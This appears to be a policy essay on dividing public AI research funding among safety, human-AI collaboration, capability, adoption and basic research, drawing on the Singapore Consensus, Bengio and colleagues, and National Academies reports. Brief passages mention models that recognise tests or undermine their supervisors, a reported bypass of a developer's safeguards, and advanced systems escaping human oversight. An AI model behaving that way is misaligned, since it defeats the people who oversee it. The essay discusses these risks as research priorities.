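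Other figures in the 2026 edition make the claim hard to accept for the market as a whole. Revenues from the most advanced models had grown by over 400% in a year, and releases of AI agents had accelerated sharply. Many buyers were evidently not waiting for assurance. They may have accepted the risk or not known about it.

The claim is more convincing for buyers who must justify their decisions to others, such as hospitals, armed forces and benefits offices. A hospital choosing an AI triage tool can't learn much from sellers' accuracy figures if each seller measures accuracy differently. A common test, run by someone independent of the sellers, would let the hospital compare products and defend its choice after a mistake.

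Common tests also resolve an apparent conflict with the public-good argument. A developer that loses sales because buyers doubt its product's reliability has a commercial reason to make that product more reliable, or to make it look more reliable, without public money. But it has little reason to pay for a test that every competitor can use, especially if its own product might score badly. On this view, public money should go first to measurement and standards, with less for making particular products dependable.

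### What countries can share

The *Singapore Consensus* describes "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors would benefit from sharing. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. For AI, it suggests cooperating on ways to verify claims about systems, standards for managing risk, and some evaluations. It argues that an AI accident or attack in one country can hurt everyone, while some safety advances give their inventor very little competitive advantage.

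Anyone in any country can copy openly downloadable models and strip out their safeguards. The 2026 contributors estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, depending on the skill. A method that permanently removed dangerous knowledge from a model before release would protect people even in countries that had not helped fund it.

This recreates the free-rider problem, with governments in place of companies. A small country might gain 6 from a research programme that costs 10, and reasonably hope that a larger country will fund it. The United States or China could be large enough to benefit even if it paid alone. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers may supply safety on their own, for example through standards that mainly serve their own interests, but warn that acting separately can also intensify a race between them. For a smaller government,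 the fact that benefits are shared across countries is therefore a better argument for a joint fund than for a national quota.

Some results should not be shared across borders. Blomquist and colleagues note that certain safety advances also make systems more capable, so publishing them may spread abilities with military uses. The problem is sharper in security research, where a description of how to steal a model or disable its safeguards helps defenders but also helps attackers until the defenders have acted on it. American advocates also have national aims. CNAS wanted the United States to lead on evaluation because countries that set the technical frameworks gain economic and political benefits. A government could publish its test methods and still pursue that aim, but it would keep classified evaluations to itself or a few allies.

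### Proposals that name the research but not the share

The CNAS submission responded to a 2025 request for comments from NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. NITRD asked how to rewrite the 2023 plan so that the United States would be the unrivalled leader in AI. Respondents had a month to reply, and the question's focus on leadership gave them a reason to present safety as a source of national strength.

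CNAS put private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times the Chinese figure. It called this money essential but insufficient, because commercial incentives alone would leave some kinds of research underfunded. It recommended that federal funding favour research that informs policy or helps carry it out, research that companies have no commercial reason to do or to publish, and research that supports the foundations of the field.

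CNAS derived several areas for investment from these criteria. Two of them, robustness and reliability for national security and the development of standards and benchmarks, are largely safety and security research. It also recommended research that prepares for rapid progress, work on AI in biotechnology, and more support for a national programme that gives universities and small companies access to computing power. Safety is therefore one of several important funding priorities, and would still have to compete with areas such as biotechnology for money. The submission supports making safety an explicit priority, but its summary does not propose a protected share.

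The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, answered the same request in its *Response to OSTP RFI*. It recommended stronger assessments of models' security, reliability and abilities; secure supply chains and infrastructure; methods for monitoring what adversaries' AI can do; and ways to test and protect groups of AI systems that interact. IAPS had also surveyed experts on 105 areas of reliability and security research to find the most promising. Such a survey can help policymakers decide what to fund within a safety budget, but not how large that budget should be, because it does not compare safety with anything else.

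The *Singapore Consensus* has a wider base. A committee of eight researchers drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including ones from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from the United States and China, discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025. They came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The committee then revised the text over several rounds of comments, aiming to keep the points participants broadly agreed on.

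The paper divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how likely a system is to cause harm and how serious the harm could be. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly, and verify the result. Control covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene if something goes wrong. The paper calls for faster investment so that safety research can keep pace with commercially driven progress, and leaves out policy questions.

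More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the second edition after a conference in May 2026. They kept the three areas and added a fourth, societal resilience, which had been a topic within the control area. It covers ways to prepare for failures and attacks that other safeguards do not stop, such as repairing vulnerable software faster and sharing incident reports. The change followed a rise in misuse, which the contributors took as a sign that prevention was not enough.

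Three kinds of work stand out as urgent in the 2026 edition:

- Prevention of misuse, and defences against it. The contributors were most concerned about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and sexual images made without consent.
- Safety of openly downloadable models. The most durable safeguard so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because users find it easy to remove protections that developers add later.
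- Tests and controls that still work when a model recognises a test or undermines its supervisors. This includes checks on the AI systems that companies now use to oversee other AI systems.

A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

A funding agency can cite an agreed list like this when it writes a call for proposals. But people who attend a conference on AI safety are likely to value AI safety, so their agreement does not show how the wider field would rank it against other research. The 2026 contributors also did not all agree on the order of the priorities within the list. An agency could use the list to learn what experts consider worth studying, but it would have to decide for itself how to divide its money.

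The 2026 contributors also describe technical solutions as far from sufficient without strong policies, and ask policymakers for transparency and reporting rules that would give researchers better evidence. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, but lacked strong enough incentives to use them. This weakens the case for a large research quota as a remedy for present harms. If a company ignores an existing safeguard, inventing a better one may change nothing, but a legal duty to use the existing one might help.

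### Where the one-third figure comes from

Bengio and colleagues addressed their call for "at least one-third" to both major technology companies and public funders. The money would pay for two groups of research. The first requires breakthroughs to make AI reliably safe, for example in understanding how models reach decisions, keeping them dependable in unfamiliar situations, and supervising systems that can produce false but convincing answers. The second would help governments manage the remaining risks through better tests for dangerous abilities and defences against AI-enabled attacks. Besides grants, the paper suggests prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises, before a product exists, to buy one that meets a set standard.

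The proposal covers more than safety and security research in the usual sense, including "ethical use", work to reduce bias, and ways to reflect the values of the many populations that AI will affect. To reach its third, a US agency that followed the proposal could count what the 2023 plan put under safety and security, and much of what it put under ethics.

One objection is that the one-third figure is arbitrary. The only reason the paper gives for it is that the amount would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if capability research also receives about a third and the rest goes to something else. If capability research received the remaining two-thirds, it would get twice as much as safety. The paper does not estimate how much harm a given sum would prevent, or compare a third with a fifth or a half.

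The public-good argument does not justify the figure of one third either. If companies spend heavily on capability and neglect safety, a government that wants to fill the gap might put far more than a third of its own AI budget into safety. If companies met the one-third target, the government might need to spend less. The right public share depends on what private funders do, and a single minimum for both does not account for that.

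Fields are also limited in how fast they can use new money well. A third of the $2.8 billion that the US administration requested for AI research in fiscal 2026 would be about $930 million, enough for about 1,300 projects at the average size of recent federal AI grants. Bengio and colleagues themselves estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If so few researchers work on the subject, an agency that had to spend a third at once might fund weak proposals or capability projects relabeled as safety research.

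The best defence of the number starts from the same estimate. Publications are an imperfect guide to spending, but if safety's present share is anywhere near 1–3%, then a tenth, a fifth and a third would all be increases, and the choice between them matters less than the decision to increase the share. The present share is itself the result of many separate choices by companies and agencies, not of a calculation, so a government that waits for an exact figure is in effect keeping one with even less reasoning behind it. Anyone who agrees with Bengio and colleagues that preparing too little is the worse mistake should also prefer a share that is too high to one that is too low.

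An exact calculation of the right share may not be available for a long time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer might divide its computing power between safety and other uses, but the results depend on assumed probabilities of catastrophe. A legislature can still write a simple fraction into law, and auditors can check it, provided they agree on what counts as safety research.

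This defence makes a convincing case for a large increase, but a much weaker one for a third specifically. A legislature that accepted it could start with a lower minimum and raise it each year for as long as good proposals outnumbered the available grants. That would still protect the money from changes in yearly priorities and give the field time to train the people needed to spend a third well.

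## The case for making human-AI collaboration a priority of its own

Advocates of human-AI collaboration research want it to be an explicit priority because it studies how a person and an AI system work together, while capability and safety researchers mostly study the system. They argue that improving a model does not by itself improve how well people work with it. Safety research, for example, can make a model more dependable and still leave that question open.

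Suppose a hospital's triage tool rates 20 of every 100 patients wrongly. The nurse who checks its ratings corrects 15 of those errors and never overturns a correct rating, so five patients are still rated wrongly. An upgrade then halves the tool's errors to 10, but the nurse has come to rely on it and corrects only three, which leaves seven patients rated wrongly. The nurse would have to catch at least half of the upgraded tool's errors for the upgrade to do no harm. These numbers are invented, but testing the tool alone could not reveal this kind of problem.

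Researchers speak of augmentation when a person with AI outperforms the person alone, and of synergy when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A pair can achieve augmentation without synergy, in which case the AI system would do at least as well without the person.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report by 11 specialists for the US Air Force's research laboratory, concluded that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. It also found that research programmes focused on AI systems alone generally overlook what a system has to do for its team. This is the main reason to make human-AI collaboration a separate priority. Capability researchers can report success when a model's score rises, and safety researchers when it fails less often. Neither group has to fund a study of people working with the model, which in a hospital would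 require nurses, psychologists and a simulated emergency department.

### Machines that replace workers and machines that help them

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) bases the economic argument on bargaining power. Workers whom a machine can replace have little leverage over their pay, while those who can do new things with a machine remain necessary and can insist on a share of what they help produce. Brynjolfsson calls this second use of AI "augmentation", a broader sense of the word than the one above. A government could share out the income of a fully automated economy, but people whose work nobody needed could do little if those who controlled the technology later stopped sharing. Brynjolfsson named this trap after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test machines by whether they could pass for human.

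He also argues that copying people creates less value than helping them do something new. If engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had leisure and plenty of pottery, but no modern medicine. Yet researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible, and managers can put a machine into one step of a process without reorganising the rest. US tax law also encourages replacing workers. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, and a company without employees owes no payroll tax.

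Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, add that a company may automate to weaken workers who have bargaining power, even if it produces less as a result. Suppose a business earns 100, of which its workers get 60 and its owners 40. If automation cut earnings to 90 and the workers' pay to 40, the owners would get 50, so they would choose to automate. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI development aims to replace workers, so the size of the bias toward automation is unknown.

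The economic argument supports a research priority only indirectly. Brynjolfsson's main remedies are tax reform and training, and research grants are one of nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. They want agencies to fund work on AI that supports people's decisions and learning, because some human-AI teams do worse than the person or the AI would alone. They consider the federal AI research budget, close to $3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024, large enough to make a difference, but do not say how much of it should go to this work.

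Better teamwork between people and AI does not always mean better jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each step, and the other helps a qualified mechanic diagnose faults and practise on realistic cases. Both might do well in a study of team performance, but the first would make the mechanic's expertise less valuable. Researchers who justify this work on economic grounds would therefore have to measure workers' skills and pay as well as accuracy.

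Critics doubt that anyone can steer technology this way. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the Washington think tank AEI that draws on the economist Joshua Gans, objects that effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the distinction between automation and augmentation as vague and undertested. Even supporters of the distinction find it hard to apply. Acemoglu and colleagues judge an AI search tool for US patent examiners only tentatively good for workers, because it might let examiners compare inventions more deeply or might simply save labour. These objections are strong when an agency tries to pick technologies for their effect on employment, but they matter much less to a study of when nurses should overrule a triage tool, because such a study needs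 no forecast of the labour market.

### What people do badly when machines do most of the work

The operational argument comes from human factors research, the study of how people use machines. The National Academies committee drew on about 40 years of work on automation, which found that people get bored while an automatic system runs well and suddenly have too much to do when it fails. They notice faults later than people who do the task by hand, and take longer to understand them. Good advice from a system improves their decisions, but bad advice makes them more likely to repeat its error. They also lose the manual skills they need to take over, and newcomers may never learn them.

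People commonly assume that a person and an AI system together will outperform either one alone. In the National Academies committee's judgement, this will happen only if people can do four things:

- understand the system and predict what it will do;
- trust it to an appropriate degree;
- make accurate decisions from its output;
- control it in time.

Parts of the report are out of date. The committee listed natural language among the things that AI handled unreliably, and expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. But its findings about boredom, attention and lost skills are about people, so they still apply as AI improves. They may even matter more, because a system that rarely fails gives its supervisor less to do and less practice.

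### Supervisors whom the law takes for granted

Many laws rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them passed or proposed legislation. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and that most research suggested people could not do it reliably. Requiring unreliable oversight can do harm, because it lets an agency justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that someone will check it, and then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

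Some of the difficulty is lack of time. Overseers may have a tight schedule and many cases to review, as Green pointed out in comments summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Another difficulty is over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely on a system too much. But someone who knows about a bias may still have it, and only an experiment can show whether a warning helps.

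Military rules raise the same problem. According to the National Academies, a 2012 Pentagon directive required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A NATO working group later listed what meaningful control requires: a free choice, the ability to change what the system does, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Researchers can test whether a particular operator, with a particular screen and time limit, meets each condition, but until someone does, the rule only states an intention.

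Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. Agencies would need research on human-AI collaboration to provide that evidence. Some studies would probably find that no form of oversight works, in which case the agency should not use the algorithm for that decision.

### What researchers want to find out

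The National Academies committee set research objectives for periods of up to 15 years. The main subjects lead to questions like these:

| Subject | Questions for research |
|---|---|
| Trust that matches reliability | What tells a user when to rely on the system and when to step in? How does trust recover after a failure? |
| Handover | Who should do which part of the task, and how should that change as conditions change? |
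| Shared understanding | How do person and system keep track of the goal, each other's tasks and each other's performance? |
| Explanation | What can a user absorb while deciding that helps to catch an error? |
| Training | Which simulated failures and unusual cases best prepare the pair? |
| Team performance | Which measurements predict how the pair will do in routine work and in a crisis? |

Explanation shows why these questions differ from those in computer science. A programmer can often query an algorithm afterwards to find out why it gave an answer. The National Academies committee distinguished this from an operator's understanding in the moment, with little time and lives at stake. Work on the other subjects is patchy. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, describes a fragmented field in which studies often isolate one phase of teamwork, or one problem such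 as trust, and neglect how teams adapt. The committee also wanted mathematical models that could predict a team's performance. In *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the committee's report, Quandt argues that building such a model is the essential first step.

The committee suggested measuring an AI system's over-promise rate, the share of relevant situations in which the system does less than people expected of it. The rate falls when the system performs better or when people expect less of it. The committee thought that accurate expectations would produce more trust and better teamwork. An experiment with the triage tool might test whether nurses make fewer mistakes if they know where the tool is weak.

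To test this, researchers could randomly assign nurses to one of two briefings and have them all rate the same 100 simulated patients, with the tool's rating on the screen. Suppose the tool is wrong about 20 patients, 15 of whom are older people with unusual symptoms. One group is told that the tool is reliable for every kind of patient, so all 20 errors contradict their briefing, an over-promise rate of 20%. The other group is told that the tool is unreliable for older people with unusual symptoms, and practises on a few such cases. Only the other five errors contradict this group's briefing, a rate of 5%.

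That drop proves little, because a tool that promised nothing would have a rate of zero. The researchers would also have to count the final ratings that were wrong, whether the nurse missed the tool's error or overruled a correct rating. The results might look like this:

| Briefing and outcome | Tool's errors missed | Correct ratings overruled | Wrong final ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reliable for everyone" | 12 | 4 | 16 |
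| Weak spots explained, hypothesis right | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Weak spots explained, hypothesis wrong | 6 | 12 | 18 |

In the last row, the briefing has made the nurses suspicious of the tool in general, so they catch more of its errors than the first group but make more mistakes overall. Adding a group that works without the tool would show whether there was any augmentation. The tool alone gets 20 ratings wrong, so the researchers could also check for synergy. They might repeat the test after a software update, since a briefing about the old version's weaknesses could mislead people about the new version's.

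### Whether autonomous systems will make the research obsolete

The main objection is that AI systems will soon need no human partner. The committee's longest-term objectives run well into the 2030s, and if most systems do better alone by then, a government will have spent years improving teamwork that nobody uses. The objection already applies wherever a pair does better than the person but no better than the AI system (augmentation without synergy), since accuracy alone would favour leaving the person out.

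Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that machines will soon surpass people at everything. They add that expecting such machines soon would be a reason to reject almost any long-term investment except in the machines themselves. They also argue that governments should prepare for several possible futures, and this argument does not depend on their forecast being right.

A better reply is that autonomy changes people's role but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who no longer rates each patient may still decide what the tool should aim for, review samples of its work, and answer for the results. As systems work for longer between checks, each check covers more, so a careless one does more harm. The National Academies committee cited research finding that the need for coordination grows with a system's capabilities. The committee also held that people remain legally and morally accountable.

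This reply holds for only part of the research programme. Findings about a particular screen layout, or about how to divide up a single diagnosis, may apply to only a few generations of models. Findings about how long people stay attentive, or how they judge work they cannot fully check, should stay useful for longer. A funder who expects rapid progress in AI should favour research of the second kind. If supervision eventually stops improving decisions, a person kept on only to take the blame is in the position Green warned about.

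### Where better teamwork helps safety, and where it harms it

If a study shows that nurses miss a certain kind of error, the hospital knows it needs another safeguard for it. Collaboration research can also make technical safety work more useful. Even if interpretability researchers learn to flag false statements, someone still has to find out whether a busy nurse notices the warning and acts on it.

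The two aims conflict when smoother teamwork makes people check the system's work less. The National Academies committee noted that appropriate trust is useful partly because it frees people to attend to other tasks. That is safe as long as the system fails only where its user expects it to. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, its user will be out of practice at catching the one error, which may be dangerous.

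Making an AI system seem more like a colleague could add to the problem. Some researchers study how far users see a system as a benevolent, communicative partner rather than a tool, and how design affects this. Design features that encourage this view may help people cooperate, but may also lead them to trust the system more than its reliability justifies. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman opposes the word "teammate", partly because it could mislead users, and prefers terms such as "supertools". The National Academies committee kept the team metaphor, replying that team members need not have equal authority or abilities, and that soldiers have long worked with animals.

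The committee also wanted AI systems with social intelligence that adapt to their teammates' needs. This is partly capability research. A system that can predict when its user will accept advice is more helpful, but the same ability would make it harder to supervise if it pursued an unintended goal.

Whether a project helps or harms safety depends a good deal on what its funder measures. Time saved and user satisfaction can both rise when people stop checking the system's output. Programmes that justify collaboration research mainly by productivity, as the US computing supplement of May 2026 did, run this risk. A funder could reduce it by requiring teams to plant rare errors in their tests and to report both any gain in speed and how many of those errors users still catch after several weeks with the system.

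## The case for putting capability, adoption and basic research first

People who would put something ahead of safety and human-AI collaboration in a public research budget have at least four reasons. Some want their country to stay ahead of a rival. Others want more people and organisations to use AI. Some computer scientists want money for basic research of all kinds, because they think nobody can predict which of it will matter. Governments of poorer countries want to catch up. These aims conflict, since a new theory of learning does little for a ministry that wants AI in clinics next year. People in these groups mostly doubt that safety should come first, or that it needs its own heading or share of the budget, though few call it unimportant.

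### Staying ahead of a rival

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a US government web page, states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The reasoning is that other countries will build on the leader's chips and models and find it costly to switch later. The leader would then earn more, have more say over technical rules and get new military abilities first. On this view, funding research that doesn't add to the lead gives rivals time to catch up.

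Supporters can also argue that these priorities serve safety. A country that falls behind could do excellent research on controlling advanced AI and still have no influence over the systems that others build. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) treats leadership as a form of protection and rules out halting technological progress as a way to guard against surprises.

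The American lead may also be shrinking. *AI innovation*, a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of AI use at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, so they may not hold for AI use as a whole. In its 2025 priorities memorandum, the White House similarly told agencies that "American dominance is not guaranteed", as quoted in Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

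US Vice President J.D. Vance made the political case in Paris in February 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Most of his complaints were about regulation. He also promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and conceded at the end that concerns about safety remain, according to lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a software-corrected text posted online. Objections to safety rules that can hold up a company's product do not by themselves count against safety research, because a research grant can hold up a product only by drawing away people who would have worked on it.

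The August strategy also tells agencies to take more technical risk and to reverse "overly risk-averse cultures" in federally funded research. Technical risk here means the chance that a project fails, rather than the chance that a finished system hurts someone. Interpretability research has a high risk of failure, so an agency could follow this advice by funding more of it.

The usual reply to the rivalry argument is that a country in a race also needs systems it can control. An episode in June 2026 supports this. According to the Wilson Center, partners of Anthropic, a US frontier developer, had reported ways to bypass the controls on its new system. The administration responded with a temporary export control that limited access for non-US persons. Five months earlier, Kratsios had told Congress that exporting American technology was one of the Action Plan's three priorities. Stronger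 safeguards might have kept the system available abroad.

Security research protects a lead even more directly. The White House wrote that potential adversaries are trying to steal emerging technologies. A rival that copies a model's files gets the benefit of the research behind it while spending almost nothing.

This reply succeeds only for some safety research. A government that wants to win has good reason to study how to control its own systems and protect them from theft. It has less reason to study harms that fall mostly on other countries, or to publish results that competitors could use. It may also accept less certainty about a system's safety if more certainty would take another year. Both sides can agree that control matters and still disagree about how much to require before deploying a system.

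Another reply is that even if the race is real, public money need not go to capability research, because American companies already invest far more in AI than the federal government spends on AI research. In its August strategy, the White House says agencies should complement private investment and take on a larger share where companies have little incentive to invest. By that rule, another general-purpose language model would be a poor use of federal money. A military system with no civilian market could be a good use, and so could control research, if companies neglect it. The rivalry argument therefore justifies federal capability research only in fields that companies avoid.

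Rivalry is not always a reason for speed either. In the same strategy, the White House wrote that mutual restraint can sometimes deny competitors an advantage and save American resources, citing the prohibitions on biological and chemical weapons. It did not extend the point to AI, where it wants a competitive advantage. An agreement on AI would need reliable ways for each side to verify the other's compliance, and research on those methods would need funding.

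### Getting AI into use

A country could build the best models in the world and gain little from them if its hospitals, schools and factories did not use them. This is the main concern in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, submitted in 2025. It is one of the 332 responses NITRD lists to the request for comments on the 2023 plan.

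ITIF saw a focus on reducing risk in many of the plan's nine strategies, and inferred an assumption that benefits would follow once risks were under control. It disagreed: "Making AI safer does not guarantee it will be usable, scalable, or adopted". It asked the government to make "unlocking AI" the guiding goal of federal research and to revise all nine strategies accordingly.

ITIF's description of the plan is only partly fair, because the strategy on safety and security was the shortest of the nine. But ITIF is right about the assumption, since even a model that never gives a wrong answer is useless to a clinic if it cannot read the clinic's records.

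ITIF's second request was for research that links technical design to performance. Its example is a tool that the Veterans Health Administration was piloting to give diabetic veterans health information, using documents it retrieves to write its answers. The agency would first decide which outcomes matter most, perhaps validity and reliability. It would then find many techniques in the research literature that might help, such as better document retrieval, filters for invented statements, and warnings when the tool is unsure, but little evidence about which of them helps most in a tool like this one. ITIF wants public research to provide that evidence.

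A study of this kind might put the same 1,000 questions to four versions of the tool. These results are invented:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Dangerous answers among the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tool | 880 | 120 | 0 | 10 |
| Better document retrieval | 940 | 60 | 0 | 9 |
| Filter for unsupported statements | 870 | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| Both changes | 910 | 40 | 50 | 3 |

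With these results, the agency would know how each change affects the answers, which it could not learn from separate papers, each written in favor of one technique. It would still have to decide whether to include the filter. Better retrieval alone gives the most correct answers, and adding the filter gives 30 fewer correct answers and six fewer dangerous ones. The agency might leave out the filter if it wanted the tool to answer as many questions as possible, but would include it if it worried most about a wrong insulin dose.

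Safety advocates answer the growth argument by saying that adoption may depend on assurance. This reply is weak for the market as a whole but stronger for hospitals and public agencies, where ITIF largely concedes the point. The study ITIF proposes would produce assurance, though ITIF does not call it that, so ITIF and a safety advocate could both fund it.

They would then disagree about which outcomes to measure. ITIF leaves this choice to the organisation that adopts the system, which makes sense when that organisation or its clients suffer from any failure. But the Veterans Health Administration has no particular reason to ask whether criminals could use the same model to write malicious software. If adopters choose all the outcomes, the results may leave out harms to outsiders.

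None of ITIF's three recommendations covers how people work with AI systems, which also affects adoption. A veteran might misread a correct answer, or trust the tool and stop calling the nurse. A government that accepted ITIF's goal would therefore have a reason to fund research on human-AI collaboration as well.

The third recommendation is for research on producing more and better data. ITIF cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that developers could use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, could supplement it, but ITIF sees three problems:

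- Synthetic data tends to leave out rare cases.
- It can contain invented facts, which a new model then learns.
- A model trained only on synthetic data gets much worse, and researchers do not yet know how much real data to mix in.

This is capability research that directly affects safety. If synthetic patient records leave out unusual heart attacks, a triage tool trained on them will probably miss those heart attacks in real patients. Safety advocates gain from this work even when the funder's only aim is a more useful product.

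ITIF also cited France, whose national computing institute was aligning its research with the country's AI ambitions, and Germany, which was creating a high-technology ministry. These examples show that other governments had similar aims in 2025, but not that the approach works.

### Research that nobody can plan

*Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) argues that the government should fund many kinds of basic research because nobody can predict where the next AI breakthrough will come from. Sixteen researchers, nearly all from US universities, wrote the paper for the Computing Research Association. They doubt that bigger models and more data will be enough to make AI safe, reliable and energy-efficient. Unlike ITIF, they want long-term research that does not focus on near-term uses or on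 fixing current models.

Their main historical example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2025 for work dating back to the 1990s. NSF funded Barto's share of that work long before companies built the method into their leading products. The Atlantic Council adds that deep learning, the other main technique behind today's models, also came out of federally funded university laboratories. TechNet (2025), an industry association, likewise told the government that companies naturally favour near-term applications and that long-term, high-risk research is a job for the state. That argument could still be right even though TechNet's members would benefit from such research without paying for it.

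Safety is part of this programme. Taufer and colleagues list seven things researchers do not yet understand about large models. Four concern how models scale and what data they need. The other three are how to interpret a model's decisions, prevent harmful attacks on it, and align its behaviour with "American values and ethics". They also want AI research to cover cooperation between people and several AI systems, with help from cognitive and brain scientists. They think a separate safety programme would risk separating these questions from the fundamental work that might answer them.

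This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about safety. If reliable control requires a new kind of model, that model may come from researchers who don't see their work as safety research. A share of funding reserved for safety could miss them if safety is defined narrowly.

But a broad portfolio still requires choices, especially when money is short. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council noted that the president's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut NSF's funding by more than half. Her colleague Lloyd Whitman pointed out that unless Congress acts, agencies can put more money into new priorities only by taking it from existing work.

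Unpredictability alone gives an agency no way to choose between proposals, but reviewers can judge how much an answer would be worth and whether anyone else is looking for it. A programme with 100 good proposals and money for 20 can use those judgements instead of drawing lots. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, suggested one such rule in its own submission, which was to set grand challenges of strategic importance where private investment is unlikely to advance American leadership. A safety advocate could use the same kind of rule to argue for more safety research.

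An agency that refuses to set priorities still favors some fields, because most of its money goes to those that already have many applicants. Bengio and colleagues put safety's share of AI publications at 1–3%. If federal grants matched that share, safety would get $33–99 million of the roughly $3.3 billion the government spends on AI research each year. Taufer and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in research on how people and AI interact, where the disciplines needed are "not well represented in our current AI funding models". A funder that wanted breadth would have to correct for this imbalance.

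The history of reinforcement learning is consistent with this reply. Barto's grants came from NSF programmes in robotics, robust intelligence, AI and cognitive science, so the portfolio's breadth came from having several headings rather than none. As a single success, his case shows that basic research can produce valuable results after decades, but not how many similar grants failed to, or whether a more directed programme would have done worse.

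So the reply shows that unpredictability is not a reason to have no priorities, but it does not refute the case for breadth. A government could make safety and human-AI collaboration named priorities and still keep most of its budget open to any good idea. The dispute is then about how much of the budget each part should get.

Shared computing power can make the choice between safety and other research a little easier because researchers in both can use the same computers, though someone still has to decide who gets time on them. Taufer and colleagues want the government to provide shared computing because few universities can afford to study the largest models and outside evaluators need access to the platforms that run them. The Wilson Center reports that one such federal programme, the National AI Research Resource, has supported more than 600 research teams.

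### Countries that want to catch up

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". For a country short of doctors, teachers and electricity, missing the benefits of AI may be the greater danger. Supporters hope that AI will let poor countries skip a stage of development, as mobile phones did. On this view, safety research seems like a luxury to fund after meeting basic needs.

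The economics of public goods strengthens the argument. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, so a safety programme in one African country would probably have little effect on the most advanced systems. If richer countries publish methods for making models safer, a poorer country can use them and spend its own money on things nobody else will provide.

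In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined how far African governments have taken this position. Their sources were the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten countries and the Union, dated 2023 to 2026. They read each document in full and rated it by hand because they judged the collection too small and varied for statistical text analysis.

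They coded each strategy for its tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), its emphasis on development, its attention to safety, and how specific it was about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the public statements by posture. "Development champions" present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" do a good deal of both.

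All 14 strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety | In strategies | In public statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

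Four governments (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) paid less attention to safety in public statements than in their strategies. Only South Africa paid more.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments neglect safety, but half the strategies scored medium to high or better. Their stronger finding is that the governments mostly discuss "proximate risks", such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They found little on structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, or advanced systems that escape human oversight.

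The study has limits, most of which Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge. They measured how governments present AI in public, not what those governments do. They excluded some material because of language problems and included only statements that focused on AI. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample covers the most active governments. The strategies also deal with AI policy in general. A government that mentions development throughout its strategy might still fund safety research without this showing in the ratings.

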